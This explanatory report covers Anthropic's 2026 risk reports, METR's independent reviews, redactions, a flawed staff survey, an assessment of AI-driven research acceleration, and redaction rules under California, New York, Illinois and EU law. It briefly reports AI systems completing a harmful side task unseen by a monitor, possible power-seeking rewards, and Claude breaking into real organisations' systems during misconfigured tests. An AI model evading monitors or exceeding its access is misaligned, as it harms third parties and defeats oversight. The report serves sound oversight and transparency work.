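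METR also asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions, and some of the answers would have interested other readers. For example, Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was significantly better than earlier models on a test of completing a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. Anthropic told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about that result but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected faults.

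Another answer concerned Anthropic's search for training exercises that might reward a model for seeking power. The automated scan had failed on 4% of the exercises, and staff had done a basic check of those by hand.

Neither fact was marked with a black bar, because neither had been in the report to begin with. They became public only because METR mentioned them. METR said it had not considered, for each piece of information it received privately, whether Anthropic should have included it.

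### The February 2026 report and the staff survey

Also in February, Anthropic published its first risk report under a new version of its policy, covering the whole company rather than one model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has about 45 pages on sabotage but only about five on automated research. Those five pages address the concern that AI models could speed up research, especially on AI itself, enough to upset the balance of power between countries or help a dangerous AI system cause a catastrophe. Anthropic rated this risk "very low", the most reassuring of the report's four ratings.

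The five pages contained no redactions for METR to comment on. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that Anthropic still relied heavily on evidence the public could not see. The evidence included internal research tests, monitoring for signs of faster progress, and the survey METR had already criticised in its review of the sabotage report. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave the underlying material out.

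Anthropic relied mainly on the survey because most of its automated tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6. The company asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. It reported that none believed the model met the threshold.

METR obtained the questions and found that this result meant much less than it seemed to. The most sceptical answer people could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, the survey would still have shown unanimous agreement that it was unlikely. Anthropic told employees in the survey's introduction that it would use the survey to help rule the higher danger level in or out. The key question was in a table of abilities "that we don't expect to see", and this wording might have encouraged people to underrate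 the model.

At first, three of the employees had answered that a replacement was likely within three months, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers and counted them all as saying no. It had disclosed the original answers in the model's system card, but METR learned in correspondence that one of the five had never directly said that the model fell short.

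METR concluded that the published evidence did not adequately support the rating, and that it would probably have disagreed with the rating on this evidence alone. It still accepted that the risk was very low, because its own tests had found clear limits to the model's abilities and people had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a field of research.

METR had read all five redacted passages in the sabotage report, and they did not greatly change METR's conclusions. The survey details, which nobody had marked as missing, undermined the main evidence for a rating. Readers who see a black bar can ask about it, and a reviewer can compare the text beneath it with the reason given for the redaction. METR's four tests work only for text that a company has written and then cut, not for evidence that was never in the draft.

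Readers saw the survey's unanimous result but had no way to learn how the survey had produced it. Anthropic may not have meant to hide the survey's flaws, since companies have to summarise and it gave METR the questions, but the effect on readers was the same as if it had.

METR expected Anthropic to correct the miscounted answer, so it wrote one review of the original report and another that anticipated the changes. METR advises readers to use the first. It shared both with Anthropic on 27 April, almost three weeks after the company announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had assessed that model in its separate *Alignment Risk Update*, and METR's conclusion about automated research did not apply to the model. Mythos Preview had also not yet had months of general public use.

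### The August 2026 report and the missing incident

Anthropic published its next company-wide *Risk Report* (2026) on 14 August, covering the period up to 15 July. The report lists the scope and transparency of redactions among the changes to Anthropic's policy since the previous report. Rules about disclosing redactions make cuts easier to notice, but they don't reveal topics the company never thought to discuss.

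In one example from the report, the filters that should stop Claude from helping with biological weapons had not run for 11 months on the platforms where contractors talk to the model and rate its answers. About 50,000 people had used these platforms, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The filters were still off when Anthropic published the February report, which did not consider the platforms. In August, Anthropic said the risk in February had been low rather than very low.

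Anthropic apparently did not know about the problem in February, so it was not withholding it. An outside reviewer might have missed it too. The setting that turned off the filters had also turned off the logging of suspicious conversations, and METR had not reviewed the sections on weapons. Anthropic later searched the contractors' messages and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it considered other unknown problems more likely after the discovery.

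Anthropic also raised its rating from very low to low for misalignment, the risk that models act on aims their developer did not intend. It had Claude Mythos 5, one of the models under assessment, review this part of the report, and published the review. For the review, which took 24 minutes, Anthropic gave the model access to internal documents, code and staff messages, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew.

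Claude's review acknowledged the conflict of interest and called the draft candid and largely faithful, but made three criticisms. One part of the draft was "more reassuring than the full record supports". A system for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some tests had leaked into the training data. Anthropic had also redacted an entire incident that Claude rated among the most informative about model alignment. Claude wrote that Anthropic could have published a more general account of it, and that "the public record is poorer for its absence".

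Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time. But it published the report without an account of the incident. In the pilot, Anthropic had added a summary of the redactions METR found material, at METR's request. Claude suggested much the same remedy this time. Even a few sentences on what kind of thing the model did, how serious it was and how Anthropic responded would have helped readers judge the rating.

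Claude's praise should count for less than its criticism. If Mythos 5 had the hidden faults that the report was meant to rule out, its favourable opinion would be worth little. A model trying to hide such faults would have no obvious reason to draw attention to a missing incident, and Anthropic accepted the criticism. Claude could also compare the draft with staff messages and code, which is a more direct way to look for silent omissions than reading the draft and asking questions.

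The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomed the August report for revealing embarrassing mistakes that the company could have kept quiet. But he considered it good news only if Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it" and the redacted material would not change the overall assessment much. Outsiders cannot check either condition, and he noted that the missing incident might be worse than those Anthropic described.

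### METR's October review and its terms

Under the revised policy, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, can request an outside review of a risk report. The Next Web and Mowshowitz pointed out in August that the trust had not requested one. METR nevertheless reviewed the misalignment section and published the result on 20 October.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as "relatively lightweight". They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had engaged them before it announced much wider access for independent evaluators, and they did not get that access.

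Anthropic also had the right to veto the review, as it had for METR's two earlier reviews in 2026.

| METR's review of | What METR worked from | Anthropic's control | Effect on the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot report | The full report, private evidence and one staff interview | Checked the text before publication | None |
| The Opus 4.6 sabotage report | The full report and private answers | Could redact or veto | METR reworded one minor criticism to reveal less about how Opus 4.6 differed from Opus 4.5 |
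| Automated research, February report | The report and private evidence | Could redact or veto | No redactions |
| Misalignment, August report | The internal report only | Could redact or veto | No redactions, but minor changes after feedback from Anthropic |

METR said that the rewording in the Opus 4.6 review did not affect any of its major conclusions. But the rewording concerned Anthropic's reassurance that the new model was similar enough to its predecessor to be very unlikely to have dangerous goals. METR thought the changes in scale and training were plausibly too large to support that inference. The pilot's only material redactions also concerned differences between models, so outsiders have twice had to rely on METR for this kind of comparison.

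A veto can influence a review even if the company never uses it, because reviewers may soften their criticism to make sure the review is published. There is little sign that METR did this. Its review of the February report was openly critical, and Jurkovic and colleagues said they had changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's checks. Anthropic also let METR say publicly that it was working on each of its two reviews in the first half of 2026, so people would have noticed if a vetoed review never came out.

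Still, the veto was hard to reconcile with the July policy, which let reviewers publish anything except confidential information. METR had written in earlier reviews that it wanted Anthropic to control only redactions. Jurkovic and colleagues expected later work to have different terms.

### Whether a reviewer's word is enough

Supporters of this arrangement can point out that METR could judge the importance of the hidden text without revealing it, when some of it would have helped Anthropic's competitors. METR's list of problems also fell from 23 to 12 over successive drafts of the pilot review, partly because Anthropic changed its documents to fix some of them. Most readers would not have known which questions to ask, and Anthropic would have had little reason to answer them.

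Merely preparing evidence for an outsider can reveal mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four times Claude broke into other organisations' real computer systems during tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but the tests were misconfigured. Anthropic found three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth in August, when it was gathering transcripts for METR and came across a set its search had missed.

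But the fourth incident also shows that a reviewer can do little about evidence the company has not found. The incident, a break-in during a test in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the model METR reviewed that spring. METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. That statement was still correct, because the break-in did not happen in public use. A report on harmful actions by that model still should have discussed the break-in, but neither Anthropic nor METR knew about it.

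The same problem affects the answers a company gives to a reviewer. In the pilot, METR's questions led Anthropic to correct its claim about pressure on the model's written reasoning. Mowshowitz reported that by August 2026 the company had found that a bug had exposed this reasoning during the scoring of some training exercises for several later models, including about 5% of Mythos Preview's. Anthropic admitted that it had found more such leaks after believing it had removed almost all of them, so an honest answer to METR's checklist could still have been wrong.

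Critics can also object that Anthropic chose the reviewer, set the terms and supplied most of the evidence. In all four reviews, METR was mainly responding to an argument that Anthropic had written. METR also needs AI companies' cooperation to do this work, so it has a reason to avoid a serious conflict with them. Publishing the evidence would let people who don't need that cooperation check it, including some who are more suspicious of Anthropic than METR is.

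METR's reasoning supports the critics on one point. It found Anthropic's published evidence inadequate but accepted the February rating because of its own tests and the public's experience with Opus 4.6. Outsiders have no such experience with some newer models. The August report disclosed Model 2, an internal system that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and that Anthropic did not plan to release. If METR finds the evidence about a model like that too weak, it cannot rely on public experience instead.

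METR's assurance is therefore good evidence that the marked redactions it read did not hide a reason to reject Anthropic's conclusion. It is much weaker evidence that Anthropic looked for problems in the right places or told METR about everything relevant. A reviewer could check more if it could choose which records to examine, and readers could better judge its conclusions if it said how much they depended on unpublished evidence.

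METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, includes a statement of that kind. Except where the report noted otherwise, no additional redacted information had been important to its conclusions. METR could not say the same in November about its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR much wider access for that assessment but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

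## METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026, with most key evidence redacted

AI companies use their own models to write code, run experiments and analyse results, including for the next model. If this speeds up research a great deal, each generation of models arrives sooner than the last, and companies and governments have less time to test each one and prepare safeguards. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, AI systems do most of the work of building better AI systems. METR spent eleven weeks in 2026 investigating how much AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic, and published its conclusions on 5 November.

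### The access and the terms

METR's investigation ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that the data covered both released and unreleased models, but that METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models or to Anthropic's internal systems.

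METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis. One member of the team had discussed a job at Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published text, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. Readers know how serious the gap is because METR had this right. Without it, METR could have published the same conclusions and left readers to assume that the visible evidence supported them.

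Anthropic had been able to veto publication of METR's earlier reviews in 2026. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto publication of their risk analyses.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company wanted such a team. Anthropic again said it had to keep some safety-related information private to prevent misuse or protect trade secrets, such as details of compute and training. Evaluators would see this material and share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" with the public. The November assessment, published three weeks later, included the conclusions but much less of the evidence.

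### Twice as fast, give or take

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice its rate between March 2024 and October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the staff who worked on the assessment shared this judgement. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, such as programming problems with a clear test of success. METR called it highly uncertain and said that it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

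The main measurement behind it was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. METR compared how fast this number had risen since October 2025 with how fast it had risen before then.

| Analysis | Multiple of the earlier rate | Months of earlier progress made in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | 23 (18 to 34) |
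| Other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 | 13 to 35 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 | 17 |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to the tests, in which case Anthropic's scores would be the better guide. The tests also have little room left to show improvement, since the strongest models are approaching the maximum scores.

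METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, though other factors had probably influenced the first jump in late 2025. On the simplest reading of these numbers, AI contributed about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without it Anthropic would have been progressing at about 1.2 times the earlier rate.

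The models were still mainly helping people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, although researchers described "signs of life". Lorica reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. That claim is broader than METR's finding, because better scores on well-specified tasks may not translate into equal progress on messier work.

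### What Anthropic removed

METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but not most of the evidence it had found most informative. It published a table of what it could and could not discuss. The withheld items included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, according to Bot Mutiny. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed, but METR said its descriptions covered every redaction important to its conclusions.

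A model can improve because its developer used more computing power or because the developer found better methods that get more from the same power. Researchers using AI would mostly affect the methods, so an outsider checking whether AI had caused the acceleration would start with the estimates of algorithmic progress, which were withheld. The 80% figure is the most important number in the assessment for anyone worried about recursive self-improvement, and the public has little to test it against.

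METR's finding that there was no obvious bottleneck is also difficult to assess, because it depends on how thoroughly METR searched, and readers cannot see which obstacles it considered or why it dismissed them. A shortage of chips, slow experiments or a lack of good ideas could each stop an acceleration that looks steady on a graph.

METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to put it together. This makes the redactions a bigger problem, because a second expert who saw the evidence might well have disagreed with METR. If the evidence had been clear, a second expert would probably have reached the same conclusion, and METR's word would have been a fair substitute. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

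Anthropic said it made the redactions to withhold confidential details that might help rival developers move faster. This reason is both commercial and safety-related, like OpenAI's reasons for hiding GPT-4's design. A rival that knew where Anthropic's methods had improved most, or which obstacle had slowed it down, could better decide where to spend its own money. Someone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast should also want to prevent that.

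The argument is weaker for the assessment as a whole, because its main conclusion may also encourage rivals, who could learn from it that using AI heavily in AI research appears to work. This is the kind of idea hazard Bostrom described. Rivals had probably heard the idea already, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both been saying similar things.

The plan had also included a check of how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion, so the information it withheld does not appear as a redaction. The public knows about this only because METR disclosed it.

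### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the July 2026 version. Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI was contributing much, and when the automation of research is a plausible cause.

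In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported this to investors, along with Anthropic's statement that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code added to the company's products.

METR read a private version of the same report. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and the company thought it more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using that version's figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

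At 1.97 times the old rate, a year produces as much progress as 23.6 months did before, and at exactly twice the rate it produces as much as 24 months did, a difference of about 11 days. No measurement of AI progress is nearly that precise, as the width of METR's later interval shows, so Anthropic could not have known whether its progress had reached twice the old rate.

The public sentence accurately stated Anthropic's best guess, and "not yet" suggested that the company expected to reach the threshold. But the sentence would have been just as true if the figure had been 1.3, so a reader could fairly conclude that the threshold was some way off. That reader would have been misled about how close Anthropic was and how unsure it was. There is no sign that Anthropic intended this, but neither of its usual reasons for secrecy explains the wording, because a competitor would have learned almost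 nothing more from "close to two, and possibly above it."

This makes the missing qualification important. METR (2026) had found the February version of this section inadequately supported, and it reviewed the August version alongside its November assessment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. The two findings are compatible, since an early warning is supposed to come before the risk is high. Someone who read only the public sentence could have accepted the first finding but would have had little reason to suspect the second.

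By November Anthropic had changed its wording, saying in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted text, thought Anthropic had already crossed it, based on the public version.

The choice of baseline could change the answer. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If AI was already helping by 2025, METR's baseline is too fast and the comparison understates the acceleration. METR itself raised the possibility that progress in that period was unusually slow, in which case the comparison overstates it.

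Anthropic had some reason to understate the acceleration, to avoid triggering its own threshold, but also some reason to overstate it, since investors might welcome the news that a company's research has doubled in speed. Outsiders would need the evidence to rule out a mistake in either direction.

### The four-company report in May

METR had published a much less redacted assessment in May 2026. It covered 16 February to 16 March and examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might operate without the company's permission. METR tested internal models, read their chains of reasoning and reviewed private evidence about how the companies controlled their agents. It also surveyed 349 researchers, engineers and managers about their use of AI tools.

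METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public evidence could appear in the public report, but had no editorial control over METR's conclusions.

The companies had about the same formal powers in May as Anthropic had in November. In both cases, a company could block publication of any private fact but could not rewrite the conclusions. Yet by METR's account, the public saw most of what mattered in May and much less of it in November, so the terms of a contract are a poor guide to how much a company will remove.

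The subject probably explains why so much was redacted. METR could describe what an agent might do, why it might try and what would stop it without explaining how the company trains its models. But an assessment of research speed has to discuss which methods are improving and how quickly, and these are among an AI company's most valuable secrets. If the subject is the reason, later assessments of the same question will have the same problem, whatever access the evaluator gets.

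### What staff may tell an evaluator

METR's interviews were useful only if employees could answer candidly, and an incident at OpenAI during the same weeks showed how uncertain that freedom can be. On 9 October, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

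The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

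Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what the three shared and what they had permission to share. But even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, an employee at any AI company who read the news could reasonably become more careful with evaluators.

One argument for strong redaction rights is that they can make staff interviews more candid. If the company can remove confidential details before publication, it has less reason to control what staff say, and staff take a smaller risk by answering fully. A company that gave up the right to redact might send a lawyer to every meeting. Redaction rights can therefore help the evaluator learn more, but the public benefits only as far as the evaluator can pass that knowledge on.

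### Accepting the price, or asking for the text

Several commentators accepted METR's findings despite the redactions. Lorica listed the redactions among the assessment's important limitations but still called the central finding significant. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the doubling had obviously been happening and said the assessment had persuaded many people to expect powerful AI sooner. He called it unfortunate that Anthropic had redacted material on bottlenecks.

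The redacted evidence is important to Mowshowitz's own forecast. He wrote that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and Cotra made a similar calculation about superintelligence, which she also called naive. Such extrapolations assume that nothing gets in the way, and the redacted evidence was about whether anything would.

Brinsa was less forgiving and complained that the public had received "the verdict without the evidence". Cotra (2026) had made the general case against such an outcome six weeks before the assessment came out, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra argued that there are no settled methods yet for measuring whether people might lose control of AI, so an evaluator has to do original science rather than just check and certify a company's claims, and other scientists need to see the evidence to judge the work. In Cotra's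 view, they would have to trust that METR was not lying, but should not have to trust its judgement on difficult scientific questions.

Cotra expected three benefits from publishing the evidence. Companies would learn from one another's safety practices, scientists outside the industry could help set standards, and the public could tell good evaluators from lenient ones. The first benefit conflicts with Anthropic's stated aim of preventing other companies from learning from the evidence. Sharing safety practices seems clearly beneficial, but a cautious company might rightly withhold a technique that speeds up research. The third benefit fully applies here, because METR said that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, and readers who cannot see the evidence have no good way to tell whether that pressure has softened its conclusions.

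Cotra conceded that evaluators would have to accept some redactions to protect companies' intellectual property. She said METR's August investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face came fairly close to the ideal. She wrote that an outsider who read that report carefully could interpret the incident about as well as she could.

The UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment. Its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote on 27 November to Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, and gave the company a week to supply the full text or explain each redaction, according to Faisal (2026), in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*.

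White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on 4 December, the day of the deadline. White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, but that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White gave this one reason for all the redactions and did not address them individually. White accepted that the secrecy "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

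Because Anthropic agreed with METR, it is less likely to have used redaction to hide an unwelcome conclusion. But their agreement doesn't help the public check the conclusion, since both had read evidence that the public had not. White also pointed out that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had just proposed a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Legislators would need a way to measure the speed to set or enforce such a limit, and Anthropic was withholding much of the evidence behind the most detailed public attempt to measure it.

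Byrne (2026) replied within the day in a letter with the same title. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but did not accept that this prevented Anthropic from showing it to a committee in confidence. He added that the company's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI developers were putting competition ahead of public safety, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

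Byrne's narrower request is harder to refuse on the grounds White gave, because a rival would learn nothing from a document that stayed with the committee. Anthropic could still worry about leaks, but its own policy promises the unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, so it already trusts many people with such secrets. Even with the full text, the committee would need its own technical advisers, whom Anthropic would also have to trust, because METR's specialists were still unsure how to read the evidence after eleven weeks with it.

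## What the law lets developers redact, and who sees the full text

Anthropic chose to publish its risk reports and wrote its own rules for redacting them. Since January 2026, California law has required large AI developers to publish certain safety documents and has limited what they may remove. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will add independent audits in 2028. In the European Union, developers that sign a voluntary code promise to give regulators an unredacted report on each of their riskiest models.

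| Rules | Grounds for redaction | Duty to mark or explain | Who holds the full text | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, US national security, and compliance with federal or state law | Describe the kind of material removed and the reason, as far as the reason allows | The developer, for five years | $1 million per violation |
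| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | The developer, for five years | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California | As in California | The developer, for five years, with access for an auditor | As in New York |
| EU code of practice | Regulators' copy: national security law only. Public summary: safety and security measures, and sensitive commercial information | None for the public summary | The developer and the EU's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the AI Act |

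### California's wording

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. When such a company releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. The company can include all of this in a system card, but it can no longer publish the card weeks after the model, as some developers did in 2025.

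Outsiders may not know whether the law applies to a particular model, because developers often withhold how much computing power they used. The California Legislature told the state's Department of Technology to consider this problem when it recommends changes to the law's definitions.

A developer may make only redactions that are "necessary" on one of the listed grounds. The law does not specify who decides what is necessary, so the developer decides first. The developer must describe the "character and justification" of a redaction, but only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", so it can say very little if a description would reveal the secret. The law also doesn't require developers to mark where they cut text. One general notice might be enough, like Anthropic's statement that some of its weapons results for Claude Opus 4 were too sensitive to publish.

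A developer can also avoid the duty to explain redactions by leaving facts out. The law requires summaries, and omitting a fact from a summary is not a redaction. METR asked for the questions in Anthropic's staff survey and found weaknesses that a summary could have left out without redacting anything. California forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and this ban could cover some omissions, but it exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances.

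The public learns least about models that a company uses only internally. Developers send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of their risk assessments for these models, normally every three months. According to a bill analysis from the California Legislature, late amendments removed these assessments from the public disclosure requirements and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. An earlier draft, listed in the bill history at CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators dropped that requirement too.

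### New York's lost right of access

New York's original bill, which the legislature passed in June 2025, would have let the state's attorney general obtain a developer's unredacted safety protocol on request, as Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains. The bill's text, in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, also lists the privacy of employees and customers as a ground for redaction, which is no longer a separate ground.

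New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes to it, and those changes became law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the changes aligned the act with California's law and gave oversight to a new office in the Department of Financial Services instead of the attorney general.

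The amended wording in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) names no official who may ask for the unredacted document. The new office may make rules requiring developers to send it their safety frameworks, but the act does not say whether those copies would be unredacted. Each large developer must also name a contact for officials' questions, but the act does not say that this person must hand over what was redacted. The attorney general can sue, and could then presumably ask the court to order the developer to produce the full text.

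### Illinois's auditors

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other.

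The auditor can read "all unredacted versions of materials published pursuant to this Act", along with anything else reasonably needed for the audit. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, and may forbid copying and restrict note-taking. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, and describes any material failures, the quality of the developer's internal controls and the kinds of information examined.

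Within 30 days, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a copy of the audit report "with appropriate redactions". It must also send the same redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. If the officials ask for access, they again receive a redacted version. But another clause exempts any unredacted audit report in the officials' possession from freedom-of-information requests, so the legislators evidently thought officials might sometimes obtain one, though the act does not specify how.

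The Illinois audit is also narrower than METR's reviews, which assessed whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusion about risk. The auditor checks only whether the developer followed the law and its own published framework, so a company could pass with a weak argument about risk as long as it had followed the procedure it described.

### Full reports for the AI Office

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers general-purpose AI models that pose what EU law calls systemic risk. Companies that sign it promise to give the AI Office a Model Report. The office enforces the EU's rules on these models. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, though the office can allow another 15 working days if it receives an interim version. The company may redact the report only if national security law requires it. For its most capable models, the company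 normally updates the report at least every six months.

These reports should contain some of a company's most valuable secrets. The code's examples include scaling laws that suggest new ways to improve a model, and new designs that use computing power much more efficiently. A regulator with this information would know a good deal about how developers were improving their models, the subject on which Anthropic redacted most of METR's key evidence. But a developer has to submit the report only when it puts a model on the market, so the AI Office may learn nothing from these reports about a model that stays inside the company.

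The public gets much less. Signatories publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and need not publish one for a model about as safe as an existing one, or safer. They may remove sensitive commercial information, and the clause on public summaries doesn't require them to show where they did so or explain why.

Signing the Code of Practice is optional. Developers may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The AI Office can still demand documents from developers that don't sign.

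### Contesting a trade secret

Anthropic redacted a passage in the Claude Opus 4.6 report as intellectual property, although METR found it only commercially sensitive. It would be a useful test of one of these laws if a developer cut a similar passage from a document the law required and called it a trade secret.

In California, an outsider could argue that commercial sensitivity is not one of the permitted grounds for redaction. The developer would probably reply that information is a trade secret if it is valuable to rivals and the company keeps it confidential. SB 53 doesn't define "trade secret", so a court might have to decide. Only the attorney general can sue. The outsider could write to the attorney general, but would have only the developer's short description as evidence.

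An employee who had seen the passage would be more useful. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the most serious risks if they report their employer to the attorney general with reasonable cause to believe it broke the law. Under the five-year retention rule, the evidence should still exist if a case begins.

New York copied California's redaction clause but has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The act also says that it creates no right for private people to sue. An outsider could complain to the new office, which might then make a rule or refer the matter to the attorney general. Under the 2025 bill, the attorney general could have asked for the redacted passage and read it.

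In Illinois, the auditor could read the redacted passage. The auditor checks compliance with the section of the law that contains the redaction clause, so an unnecessary redaction is a breach that the auditor could report if it were serious enough. The developer would then redact the auditor's report before publishing it, and might remove the details of the disagreement as another trade secret. It would still have to describe that second redaction, and omitting a finding that the developer had broken the law from the public summary would be dishonest. An outsider would at least know that an independent auditor had looked, but could not sue either.

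The European code would make the label harder to attack, because "sensitive commercial information" plainly covers the passage. But the AI Office should already have the full report and could judge whether the public needed to know more. The Chinese journalist 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that the Commission has opened a tool for public complaints, and also describes a confidential channel for whistleblowers. It is hard for the public to know what to complain about, though, because a summary need not show where it leaves something out.

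### Enforcement so far

By early December 2026, neither the New York law nor the Illinois law had taken effect, so nobody could have enforced their redaction clauses. California's attorney general was the only state official who could sue over a redaction under these laws.

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers, including the power to impose fines, on 2 August 2026, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November, the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, as Uuk reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

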